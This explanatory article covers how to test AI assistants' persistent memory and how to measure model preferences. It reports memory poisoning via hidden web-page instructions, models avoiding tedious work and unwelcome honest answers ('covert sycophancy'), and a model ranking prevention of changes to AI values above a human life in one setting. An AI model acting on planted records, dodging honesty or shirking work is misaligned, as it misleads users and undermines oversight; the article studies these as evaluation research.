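| | ChatGPT (June 2026 design) | Claude (August 2026 design) | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it writes records | In the background, from past chats | During the chat, topic by topic | When the user asks it to save something; it also searches past chats and connected apps |
| What the user can read | A summary that may leave things out, and sources under some replies | The full list of topics | The list of saved facts and, for eligible users, a memory summary |
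| How to run it without memory | Start a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized" | Pause memory | Turn off saved facts, past chats and connected apps |

### Which records reach the model

The context window may not have room for everything the assistant could use. Venkatachary says that Gemini 3's window holds one million tokens and that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google calls its method of choosing and condensing the material "context packing". OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for personal context only when doing so is likely to improve a response.

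Neither description allows an outsider to calculate which records will get through. An older system does, because its designers published the formula. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model, and each character kept a long list of observations. To decide which ones to show the model, the software scored every record:

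score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls with the time since the software last retrieved the record. Importance is the model's rating of how much the event matters, and relevance measures how close the record's meaning is to the current situation. The software rescales each score so that the lowest value among the candidate records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

Suppose the travel assistant used this sum when its user asked for a flight to Vienna, and suppose these were the candidates:

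| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers aisle seats | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Missed the onward flight after a 35-minute connection | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Spends a week in Lisbon | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

If the context window has room for only two records, the model receives the ones about the missed connection and the week in Lisbon. Her seat preference is stored and is the most relevant record, but the assistant will not use it because that record scores a tenth of a point below the least relevant one, which is recent.

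Giving relevance slightly more weight would fix this case. If relevance is multiplied by a weight *w*, the aisle record scores 0.2 + *w* and the Lisbon record stays at 1.3, so the aisle record is retrieved for any *w* above 1.1. But the formula can also make the mistake worse over time, because it measures recency from the last retrieval. Each time the assistant retrieves the Lisbon record, that record's recency score goes back up while the aisle record's keeps falling, so a record that narrowly misses retrieval once is more likely to miss it next time.

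The example also shows why a direct question is a weak test of use. If the user asks "Which seat do I like?", Lisbon and the missed flight have little to do with the question, so the assistant easily picks out the aisle record. It answers correctly, then books her a window seat to Vienna. Testing whether the assistant uses what it stores requires a task in which the record matters but nobody mentions it.

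Retrieval can also bring in too much. Venkatachary reports that Gemini sometimes relies on a personal detail where it doesn't belong, a fault Google calls "tunnel vision". It may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or assume that a user asking about socks wants running socks because she has a marathon coming up. These cases count as remembering because the record changes behaviour, but the change is unwanted. A test should include some tasks where the record ought to make no difference.

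### A causal test of remembering

In *Remembering* (1966), the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued that remembering an event requires more than describing it correctly. The past event must help to produce the present description through a trace that the person has kept since the event.

The second requirement rules out cases like this one. A man tells a friend about an accident he was in. Later he loses all memory of it, and the friend tells him the story back. If he now describes the accident, his original experience is one of the causes of what he says, since without it the friend would have had nothing to repeat. But he isn't remembering the accident, because the causal chain from his experience to his description passes through his friend.

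Gemini users can create the same situation in a few minutes. Google lets them upload memories and entire chat histories from other companies' assistants, and Gemini can then describe conversations it never had. Its answers may be accurate, and they depend on its stored records, but the user supplied those records and the conversations took place with a different assistant. It is correct to say that Gemini has information about those conversations, but not that it remembers having them.

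A past conversation can affect a persistent assistant's answer in three steps: the conversation produces a record, the record enters the context window, and the record then influences the answer. To show that the conversation produced the record, a tester needs the chat log or the record's date and source. The tester can check the other two steps by experiment.

The simplest experiment is to change the record and see whether behaviour follows. Suppose a tester asks for the same flight in 20 new conversations with the aisle record in place and in another 20 with the record removed. In invented figures, the assistant books an aisle seat 19 times with the record and 7 times without it. The 7 matter because they show how often it would pick the aisle anyway. The estimated effect of the record is

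19/20 − 7/20 = 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60

or 60 percentage points. If the record made no difference, the 26 aisle bookings would fall at random across the two groups, and 19 or more of them would land in the first group only about once in 14,600 tries. A single booking with the record in place would have told the tester very little.

A tester learns more from rewriting a record than from removing it. If the tester changes a seating entry to "prefers window seats" and the assistant switches to booking window seats, its behaviour depends on the record's content and not just on whether the record exists.

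The planted fact should be hard to guess, such as a preference for row 17, so that a model guessing from what most passengers like will almost never get it right. The request mustn't contain the answer, and it has to come in a new conversation, because the old one still holds the original remark. The test also has to run where the assistant can use the stored fact. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, so a record that seems to have vanished may belong to another project, and its agent Cowork uses memory only when it runs in the cloud.

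Ordinary users can run a rough version of this with the controls in the table above. Those controls remove every record at once, so a changed answer shows that some record mattered but not which one. Developers have finer control with a beta tool that Anthropic offered them in late 2025. With this tool, Claude keeps its notes as files in a directory that it checks before starting a task, and a developer can change one file without changing the others.

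OpenAI and Google also label replies that used personal information. OpenAI warns that the sources it shows may not include every factor behind a response. Google's label can be wrong, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The labels are useful for deciding which record to change first, but changing it is still necessary.

### Events that never happened

An assistant that fills gaps with plausible details will do well on any test that covers only real events. To catch this, the test can include questions about invented events, such as "What did I dislike about the hotel in Porto?" when the user has never mentioned Porto. The assistant should reply that it has no record of that hotel.

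Suppose two assistants are each asked 20 questions about real events and 20 about invented ones. Assistant A answers 18 of the real ones correctly but makes up answers to 8 of the invented ones. Assistant B answers 15 of the real ones correctly and makes up an answer to 1 of the invented ones. A scores higher on real events, 90% to 75%, but B gives more correct replies over all 40 questions, 34 to 30. B is probably the better choice for a user who acts on what her assistant tells her about her own past, although A would do better on most headline scores.

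When an assistant describes an event that didn't happen, the tester should check the memory store. If nothing there supports the story, the model made it up while answering. If an entry does support it, the error was already in the store, and the assistant may repeat it in every later conversation.

Google's list of Gemini's faults shows how such errors arise. Gemini may infer that a user loves heavy metal from a receipt for concert tickets that were a birthday present for his brother. It may recommend the second book in a series to somebody who returned the first one the next day, because it tends to treat a purchase record as a completed purchase. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* adds a parent who has hundreds of photos from a golf course but doesn't like golf and was there for his son. In each case, the wrong conclusion comes from an accurate record. If the assistant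 saves the conclusion without its source, the conclusion looks like something the user said.

Some false records are deliberate. Ding and colleagues describe poisoned memory. An attacker plants it during an ordinary interaction, and it takes effect much later, after the attacker has gone. For example, a web page could contain hidden instructions to record that the user always stays at a certain hotel. That record would pass the editing test because the assistant's recommendations would depend on it, and only its source would reveal that it was planted. Ding and colleagues use the term "the missing gate" for validation, the stage that should check a new record before the assistant relies on it.

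### Facts that change

Users change their minds, and the world changes without their saying anything. An assistant needs different abilities to keep up with each.

For the first kind, the tester states a new preference, opens a new conversation and sets a task that depends on it. Venkatachary admits that Gemini sometimes misses corrections, and gives the example of a user who says he doesn't usually eat steak but gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The tester therefore needs to repeat the test after some days, and again after any background consolidation, since the old preference may survive in a summary written before the correction. Ding and colleagues find that researchers have studied how agents revise a record, but not how the revision spreads to anything derived from that record. They also warn that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it is retrieved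 more strongly. The summed retrieval score in *Generative Agents* would allow this if the model had rated the old summary as more important than the correction.

Suppose the travel assistant has an entry "prefers aisle seats" and another derived from it, "pays extra for aisle seats on long flights". The user says she now wants window seats. If only the first entry changes, the assistant books window seats on short flights but still pays extra for aisle seats on long ones. A tester who tried only one short flight would wrongly report that the update had worked.

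Records that become false as time passes are harder to keep correct, because no message arrives to trigger a change. OpenAI gives the example of a record that the user's birthday party is next Saturday, which becomes false the day after the party. OpenAI says the 2026 system rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. In its demonstration of a stale memory, a user who is back home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open and gets a list of all-night places in Singapore. A tester can check for this problem by asking the same question before and after the date in the record.

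Some failures to keep up with changes in a user's life shouldn't count as memory failures. Google warns that Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. If the user never mentioned the breakup and no connected app shows it, Gemini has no information about it to remember. Its mistake is treating an old record as current.

### Records the user deletes

Deleting a record and deleting the conversation it came from are separate actions, and makers handle them differently. When OpenAI introduced saved memories, its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* warned that deleting a chat would not delete the memories saved from it. To remove a saved fact from ChatGPT now, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it. She also has to check the memory summary, her other chats (including archived ones), her uploaded files and any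 connected apps.

A background process that builds records from past chats can build them again. OpenAI says that if a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in her history. A deleted record can therefore come back if the user has not also deleted the chat it came from.

Under Claude's older design, deleting a conversation removed it from the daily synthesis within 24 hours. Anthropic says that under the new design, entries made from a deleted conversation stay until the user deletes them too, so someone who still relies on the old rule will leave records behind.

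To look for leftover copies, a tester can mention an unusual fact in two separate conversations, wait for consolidation to run, and then delete the main record. In new conversations, she asks about the fact directly, gives the assistant a task that depends on it, and requests a general summary of the information the assistant has about her. If the fact turns up, she can remove the remaining sources one at a time until it no longer appears.

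If the fact doesn't turn up in the replies, that shows only that the assistant no longer uses it. ChatGPT has a "Don't mention this again" option that reduces references to something without deleting its source, and a tester watching only the replies could easily mistake this for deletion. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. Questioning the assistant would not reveal these copies. Ding and colleagues describe forgetting in current agents as a change in what the software retrieves, not as erasure.

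Training also complicates these checks, because OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. If a later model is trained on this data, its weights could retain some trace that deleting a record would not remove. Past chats could then affect the assistant's answers without going through the memory store.

### What the benchmarks measure

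OpenAI tested its three designs on recalling facts about the user, following the user's preferences, and answering questions whose right answer changes over time. According to a press report in The Decoder, recall of facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new system. Another press report, Arora's (2026) *ChatGPT can now remember better*, gives the same figures for 2025 and the new system.

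| OpenAI's test | 2025 system | 2026 system | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% | 14.9 |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% | 16.0 |
| Staying current | 52.2% | 75.1% | 22.9 |

The Decoder reports that preference-following rose from 31.4% to 71.3% but does not give the year of the lower figure. It is probably the 2024 score, which would fit Arora's 55.3% for 2025. Both reports take their numbers from OpenAI, which built the questions, ran the tests and sells the product, so their agreement shows little more than that the journalists copied the numbers correctly. The trend is still believable, but the new system gets about one in four time-dependent questions wrong and fails to follow a preference slightly more often than that.

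Researchers outside the companies began with tests of recall. LoCoMo (Maharana and colleagues, 2024) asks questions about long machine-written conversations between two invented people, spread over up to 35 sessions. Some questions have no answer in the text, so the test catches some false recall. LongMemEval (Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about a user's chat history and also covers updated facts, dates and the ability to say "I don't know". Commercial assistants' accuracy fell by about 30% when they had to retain information over many sessions.

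LoCoMo and LongMemEval are now too short to test memory stores well. In the original paper, an average LoCoMo conversation has around 9,000 tokens, so Gemini 3's window could hold more than a hundred of them. The smaller version of LongMemEval, at roughly 115,000 tokens, also fits. A model that reads the entire history in one window can do well without storing, selecting or updating anything, and a high score then reflects how well it reads. Such a system isn't always-on in Ding and colleagues' terms.

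Later benchmarks try to prevent this. MemoryAgentBench (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) gives the agent the text piece by piece, so that it has to store some of the information as it reads. One part supplies facts and later contradicts some of them, and the agent has to answer from the newer versions. When a question required combining several such facts, most of the systems answered fewer than one in ten correctly. The models dated from early and mid-2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the figure is a better guide to which task was hard than to what current assistants can do.

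HaluMem, also from 2025, tests a memory system at three points: what it extracts from a conversation, how it updates existing records, and how it answers. It found that errors build up during extraction and updating, then carry over into the answers. Testing each point separately is more useful to a developer than one overall score, because a wrong seat caused by a bad note needs a different fix from one caused by bad retrieval.

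Even these tests leave out much of what can happen to a record. Ding and colleagues found more research on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it, recovering from mistakes or giving records up in the works they surveyed. They say the rarest capability is rollback, which means undoing a bad record and its consequences. They present the collection as an overview of the field and not a complete count, so the finding is about where researchers have put their effort. It doesn't show how often products fail.

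Ding and colleagues propose six questions to ask of any stored item. For "prefers aisle seats" they might go like this:

| Axis | Question about the aisle record |
|---|---|
| Authority | What allows this record to decide a booking, and does it also allow the assistant to pay extra? |
| Scope | Does it apply only to her flights, or also when she books for her sister? |
| Mutability | Can she or the software revise it, or let it lapse? |
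| Provenance | Did she say it, and when, or did the software infer it from two bookings? |
| Recoverability | If it is wrong, can someone undo it along with the bookings and summaries that relied on it? |
| Actionability | Is it a piece of evidence, a preference, a rule, or an instruction to carry out? |

A benchmark that only tests whether the assistant recalls her seat preference would give full marks to one that failed on every row. That assistant could still spend her money on the preferred seat, apply the preference to her sister, and be unable to show where the preference came from.

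The survey introduces a pilot test, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, to score these matters directly. It gives an agent a stream of events and then examines a snapshot of the agent's stored state, so an agent that answers well but keeps a record it should have deleted can't pass. So far, the pilot has mainly shown which necessary details, such as a record's source or permissions, current memory software doesn't expose for inspection.

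## Testing whether the assistant has stable preferences

An assistant's own preferences may not appear in its memory store, so a tester has to infer them from its choices. To claim that the travel assistant prefers itineraries to receipts, the tester needs to observe many choices under conditions that rule out the task queue, the developer's instructions and the user's needs as the cause.

### Setting up the choices

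The tester offers the assistant two tasks, asks it to pick one, and then makes it do that task. The choice is a revealed preference. If the assistant only names a favourite, without having to do the task, its answer is a stated preference. Stated and revealed preferences often differ in people, so a tester shouldn't assume that they match in an assistant.

The tasks should differ only in kind. A choice between three itineraries and thirty receipts would mostly test whether the assistant picks short jobs. The tasks should also be equally urgent, and the tester removes any instruction or stored entry that favours one of them.

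Each trial must take place in a new conversation, and a persistent assistant must start each one with the same copy of its memory store. Otherwise it may record in one trial that it chose itineraries, read that record in the next and choose them again because of it. A hundred trials would then provide little more evidence than one.

The tester then changes things that shouldn't affect a stable preference, such as the order of the two options, their labels, the wording of the question and the job the assistant is doing when asked. Six kinds of task make 15 pairs, so 20 trials of each pair in each order require 600 choices, before any change of wording or setting.

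### Removing the effect of position

Language models often favour an option because of its position in the list. Suppose the assistant picks itineraries over receipts 90 times in 100 when itineraries come first, and 50 times in 100 when they come second. A tester who used only one order would report either a strong preference for itineraries or no preference at all.

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning paired choices into a scale, separates the two influences. It gives each kind of task a score β. With an added term α for position, the probability that the assistant picks task *i* over task *j* when *i* comes first is

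P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ + α))

and α changes sign when *i* comes second. The formula is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of times the assistant picked the task divided by the number of times it didn't:

itineraries first: ln(90/10) = 2.20 = (βᵢ − βⱼ) + α

itineraries second: ln(50/50) = 0 = (βᵢ − βⱼ) − α

The preference is half the sum of the two log-odds, which is 1.10. The position effect is half their difference, which is also 1.10. Putting the preference into the formula with α set to zero gives 0.75, so the assistant would pick itineraries 75% of the time if position had no effect. With 100 trials in each order, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 81%. The second order produced an even split because the preference for itineraries and an equally strong bias towards the first option cancelled out.

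Researchers often report these scores in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. One unit of log-odds is about 174 points, so this preference comes to about 191 points.

With more than two kinds of task, a tester can use the scale to predict one preference from others. If the assistant also prefers receipts to visa forms by 0.50, it should prefer itineraries to visa forms by 1.60 and pick them in 83% of trials. The tester can fit the scale without data from that last pair and then check whether the prediction holds.

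### Checking for cycles

An assistant might pick itineraries over receipts, receipts over visa forms, and visa forms over itineraries, which is a cycle that no ranking fits. Three paired choices have eight possible combinations of results, and two of these are cycles, so an assistant that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, on average. An assistant that always picked the first option would produce cycles at the same rate if the tester shuffled the order.

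The tester has to count cycles separately because a fitted scale can hide them. Suppose the assistant chooses task A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in 80% of trials. The best-fitting scores for the three tasks are equal, so the scale predicts an even split for every pair. The assistant then looks indifferent, although its choices follow a strong pattern.

Some cycles come from chance. Take an assistant whose choices fit a single scale perfectly, with a 75% preference between neighbouring tasks and therefore 90% between the two at the ends. If the tester offers each pair only once, about 11% of triplets will still be cycles:

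0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.1125

If cycles become less frequent, the assistant's preferences may have become more consistent or only stronger. Presenting each pair of options several times and using the majority choice removes most accidental cycles.

### Tests in which models had to do the work

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments of this kind on 20 models from ten providers. The models ranged from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

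*Tedium.* The model chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and then completed the one it chose. Three of the tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues. For most tasks, the lengths ran from 5 items against 10 to 80 against 160. A model that picks the shorter version may only be keeping its output short, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that needed the same amount of text. For each model, they averaged how often it chose the shorter version over a range of lengths, then subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones.

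Models usually cut tedious work short more often than creative work. The gap was larger in more capable models, with capability measured by an index that combines several benchmarks. The correlation between the gap and the index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before they answer, and 0.58 among the nine that ran without such reasoning. The second correlation could be due to chance.

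In the test using questions, the model picked one of two questions and answered it. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora, a question-and-answer website. A language model wrote the other 20, working backwards from essays that the tested models had produced when told to write about anything they liked. Nearly every model ranked these 20 "leisure" questions highest, followed by explanations of concepts and troubleshooting. All 20 models ranked requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations low. The gap between a model's top and bottom categories was typically more than 600 Elo points, and a 600-point gap corresponds to a 97% chance of picking the higher-ranked category.

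The leisure result is confounded by authorship, because a model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote all the others. The model was prompted to imitate casual human questions, but the tested models also favoured well-written questions, so part of the leisure effect may come from the writing rather than the subject.

In a further analysis of 514 questions, the researchers had the models label each question on 15 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant:

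| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked over a similar question without it |
|---|---|---|
| High scope for a helpful answer | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of causing harm | −120 | 33% |
| Honest answer probably unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Explicit obscenity | −463 | 6% |

Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome honest answers "covert sycophancy". They think training may have led models to avoid an awkward question instead of flattering the person who asks it. The avoidance is well supported, since the effect has the same direction whether the analysis uses each model's own labels or the majority label. Its size is less certain, because the figure of −310 relies on each model's own labels, and whatever leads a model to avoid a question might also lead it to label the honest answer unwelcome. The experiment also always offered another question to answer,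 so it doesn't show what a model would do if a user asked only whether her business plan was hopeless.

*Occupations.* The model picked one of two professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark published by OpenAI, and began work on it. Tasks from professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest and those from real estate lowest. Models agreed with one another less about tasks than about questions, with a median rank correlation of 0.53 for tasks and 0.79 for questions. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.) This is the weakest of the three tests of revealed preference, because the prompt mentioned reference files that the model didn't yet have and the software cut each answer off after 300 tokens without warning.

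Position mattered a great deal in both the question and the occupation experiments. Positive figures in this selection mean that the model favoured the first option, and negative figures that it favoured the second:

| Model | Questions (Elo) | Occupations (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +483 | +964 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −263 | −639 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −284 | +196 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −162 | +34 |
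| GPT 5.4 | −62 | −78 |

When a model has no preference between two options, a position bias of 964 points makes it 257 times as likely to choose the first as the second. Sonnet 4.6 favoured whichever question came second but whichever occupation came first, so a tester can't use the position bias measured on one set of tasks to correct the results of another. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases on average.

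More capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles on the questions. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices because they considered inconsistent choices incoherent even when position causes them. That is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the choices, but it mixes position bias into the evidence about preferences. When they left out the models with strong position bias, the correlation weakened slightly to −0.60 for questions, but shrank to −0.25 for occupations, which is indistinguishable from no relation. More capable models also had stronger preferences, which alone would reduce cycles.

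No memory carried over between trials. Each prompt contained the whole choice, and each session in which a model had free time and a set of tools started in a fresh environment with no files. The results therefore describe dispositions that every assistant built on a model starts with, not preferences that formed through use.

Wang and colleagues also argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. The aversion to tedious work is one example, since developers have good reason to reward doing such work well. But the researchers had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they couldn't tell whether the aversion comes from those stages or from the human writing the models first learned from, which includes many complaints about dull chores.

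### Utility engineering and its critics

Much of the recent interest in model preferences began with an experiment in which the models never had to act. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which state of the world they would prefer. They treated the value of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which gives

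P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this one lets a model be steady about some outcomes and erratic about others.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triplets were cycles, and a single scale predicted choices better as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow larger. GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long software logs.

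Some researchers read position effects as a sign of indifference. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car. Averaging the two orders turned the close cases into even splits and improved the fit of the preference scale. The researchers take this as strong evidence that when a model picks "A" in both orders, or "B" in both, it is expressing no preference. But a fixed bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern, because it would decide close comparisons and be outweighed by large differences in value. Averaging would then improve the fit too. The evidence supports presenting both orders, whichever explanation is right.

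Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a scale to a fixed list of choices. They reason that a model that really prefers A to B should also prefer a better version of A to B. To test this, they took 100 of the original outcomes and compared seven versions of each (the original, three weaker and three stronger) with 30 fixed alternatives. The model passed for a given outcome and alternative if it never picked a stronger version over that alternative less often than a weaker one.

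| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A single dip from 50% to 48% fails the whole ladder, but a model that never picked any version of the outcome would pass with a flat line. The percentages are therefore poor measures of how much of a model's values is coherent. Comparing results within each row is more informative, because the questions and the model stayed the same and only the reasoning changed.

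Economists' methods help with a different problem, which is that a wrong or careless choice can look like a weak preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines ten established economic choice tests and estimates preferences and decision errors together. For one-off decisions it assumes that better options are more likely to win and that the model sometimes lapses and picks at random. For two options, the usual form of such a rule is

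P(*i*) = (1 − ε) / (1 + e^−(Uᵢ − Uⱼ)/τ) + ε/2

where U is the value of an option, τ the amount of noise and ε the rate of lapses. The travel assistant's 75% could reflect a mild preference with no lapses. It could also reflect a very strong preference in an assistant that lapses half the time. A tester can separate these by making the receipts much more tedious. In the first case the share of itineraries should rise towards 100%, and in the second it should stay near 75%. When the same researchers infer preferences from repeated games, they also allow for a bias towards repeating earlier moves, which is another reason to start each trial in a new conversation.

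Mistaken beliefs can also look like preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) elicits a model's beliefs as well as its choices, to tell whether a bad decision came from a factual error or from a preference that differs from the user's. A travel assistant that books a 35-minute connection might underestimate the risk of missing it, or give a cheap fare more weight than the user would. The paper finds that models fall short of maximising expected utility, the standard of rational choice in economics, but still treats the method as useful.

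### Choices made inside another task

Assistants rarely face a bare choice between A and B. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) presented choices as part of a writing task. Five models made more than 1.2 million paired decisions, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no task. The models could reason briefly before answering.

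In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had language models compare 15 countries on traits such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the surrounding job significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 3 of 30. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, had a significant effect in 8 of 150, about as many as expected by chance. Trhlik and colleagues agree with Mazeika and colleagues that rewording matters little, but they find that the surrounding job matters much more.

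In another experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, including lives saved, sums of money and changes to the AI itself. The broad order hardly changed between jobs, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of jobs. Exchange rates between outcomes also varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. That ratio overstates the usual instability because it compares the extremes of five estimates. The typical shift between two settings was a factor of 1.55. In one striking case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay and ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. With no job, it didn't do so for any region.

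These shifts may not be changes in preference. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what suits a Reddit post, and a model writing the video script is writing words for the user to say. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences change or only its estimate of what the user expects. The bare question isn't a neutral baseline either, because it pushed all five models' country rankings towards richer countries. If the travel assistant chooses itineraries from a list of chores, a tester can't assume that it would have the same preference while drafting an expense report.

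Anthropic has found something similar in its own models. It includes preference tests in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their testing. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that paired choices changed substantially with who asked and how, though only in a narrow scenario about the model's welfare. Wang and colleagues add that the cards for Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 cover revealed preferences on only five dimensions (harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency). All of these results come from one family of models.

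### Allowing the assistant to have no preference

A forced choice makes the assistant pick an option even when it has no preference. Suppose the travel assistant may answer "no preference", and in 100 trials it does so 80 times, picks itineraries 15 times and picks receipts 5 times. It picks itineraries in 75% of the 20 trials where it makes a choice. If the tester forbids the neutral answer and the other 80 trials split evenly, it picks itineraries in 55% of all 100. The assistant's disposition is the same in both tests, so a report should give the counts for itineraries, receipts and "no preference".

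Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this matters in 24 models. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by each model's stated preferences, which it gave by comparing the values directly, and by its revealed preferences, which it showed by choosing between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. The models didn't have to carry out those actions, so "revealed" has a weaker meaning here than in the tedium experiment, where the model had to do the sorting it chose.

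When models had to pick a side in both the direct comparison and the dilemmas, agreement between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. Agreement rose when the researchers allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers in the direct comparison only. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Leaving these neutral answers out of the ranking removed comparisons on which the model had no firm preference. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to produce a reliable ranking.

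The claim that "models don't act on their stated values" could therefore be true or false of the same model, depending on the answer options. Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This seldom brought the model's choices closer to that ranking and often moved them further from it, most consistently in Claude models. Writing an assistant's stated values into its instructions or memory store does not guarantee that its choices will follow them.

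### Offering preferred outcomes as a reward

People usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do too. They had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. For each model, they fitted a scale to some of its choices, and the scales predicted 94% of the rest. They then told the model that if its writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. The writing included essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. A panel of language models judged it without knowing the reward.

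| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges favoured the side named first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to how well the models wrote. The rows for urging and role show that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman also found that larger differences in preference did not help and that, for essays, reasoning did not help either.

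The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction. They did worse work for harmful causes, which shows that text about the outcome can affect the work, though this could result from training to withhold help from such causes. The rewards were also states of the world rather than tasks. A closer test would be to promise the travel assistant that it can plan an itinerary next if it sorts the receipts well, then compare the quality of its sorting with that when it is promised more receipts.

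Zhou and Ackerman suggest that the feelings that accompany motivation in people may also be absent in these models. Their experiment gives little evidence either way, since it measured only the quality of writing. It is evidence against inferring effort from choice, though, because an assistant can regularly choose to plan itineraries without working harder for the chance to plan one.

### Which disagreements come from the method

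When the same model gives different results because the tester changed the rules for answering, the disagreement comes from the method. The clearest case is the gap between stated and revealed preferences. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two was 0.2 under one set of permitted answers and 0.7 under another, with nothing else changed.

Researchers disagree about whether preferences are stable partly because they changed different things in their tests. Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording and added irrelevant text, while Trhlik and colleagues varied the job. Both can be right, in which case sensitivity to the job is a real property of the models. Some models are more sensitive than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its country choices significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 15.

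This is compatible with the finding that more capable models are more coherent, even though Sonnet 4.6 is much the stronger of the two. A model can have no cycles within any one setting and still rank things differently in each, so it would count as coherent by the number of cycles but unstable when its rankings are compared between settings. The ladder test uses yet another standard, and GPT-5.4 scored lower on it than the smaller Mini. That comparison covers only three sizes of one model family, which is too few to overturn the trend across 20 models, but it shows that the trend depends on how the tester defines coherence.

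Results also differ between models when the test stays the same. On identical questions, Llama 3.3 70B strongly favoured the first option, while GPT 5.4 showed almost no such bias. When the dilemmas included neutral answers, some small Mistral models chose them almost every time, while several Llama models kept making firm choices. Wang and colleagues also cite economic experiments by Buchanan and Foster in which every model avoided risk, but to very different degrees. A tester therefore has to measure an assistant's preferences again when the provider replaces its model.

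## Tracking how preferences change as records accumulate

Tests that start every trial from an empty or identical memory store measure how an assistant behaves before anyone has used it. After twelve weeks with one user, the travel assistant may choose differently. The new choices could reflect the user's wishes, or they could come from a single line the assistant once wrote about itself.

### Where a preference can come from

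The travel assistant's habit of starting with itineraries could come from training, from the developer's standing instructions, from an entry in the user profile such as "wants her itineraries done first thing", or from a note the assistant wrote about itself, such as "I prefer planning itineraries".

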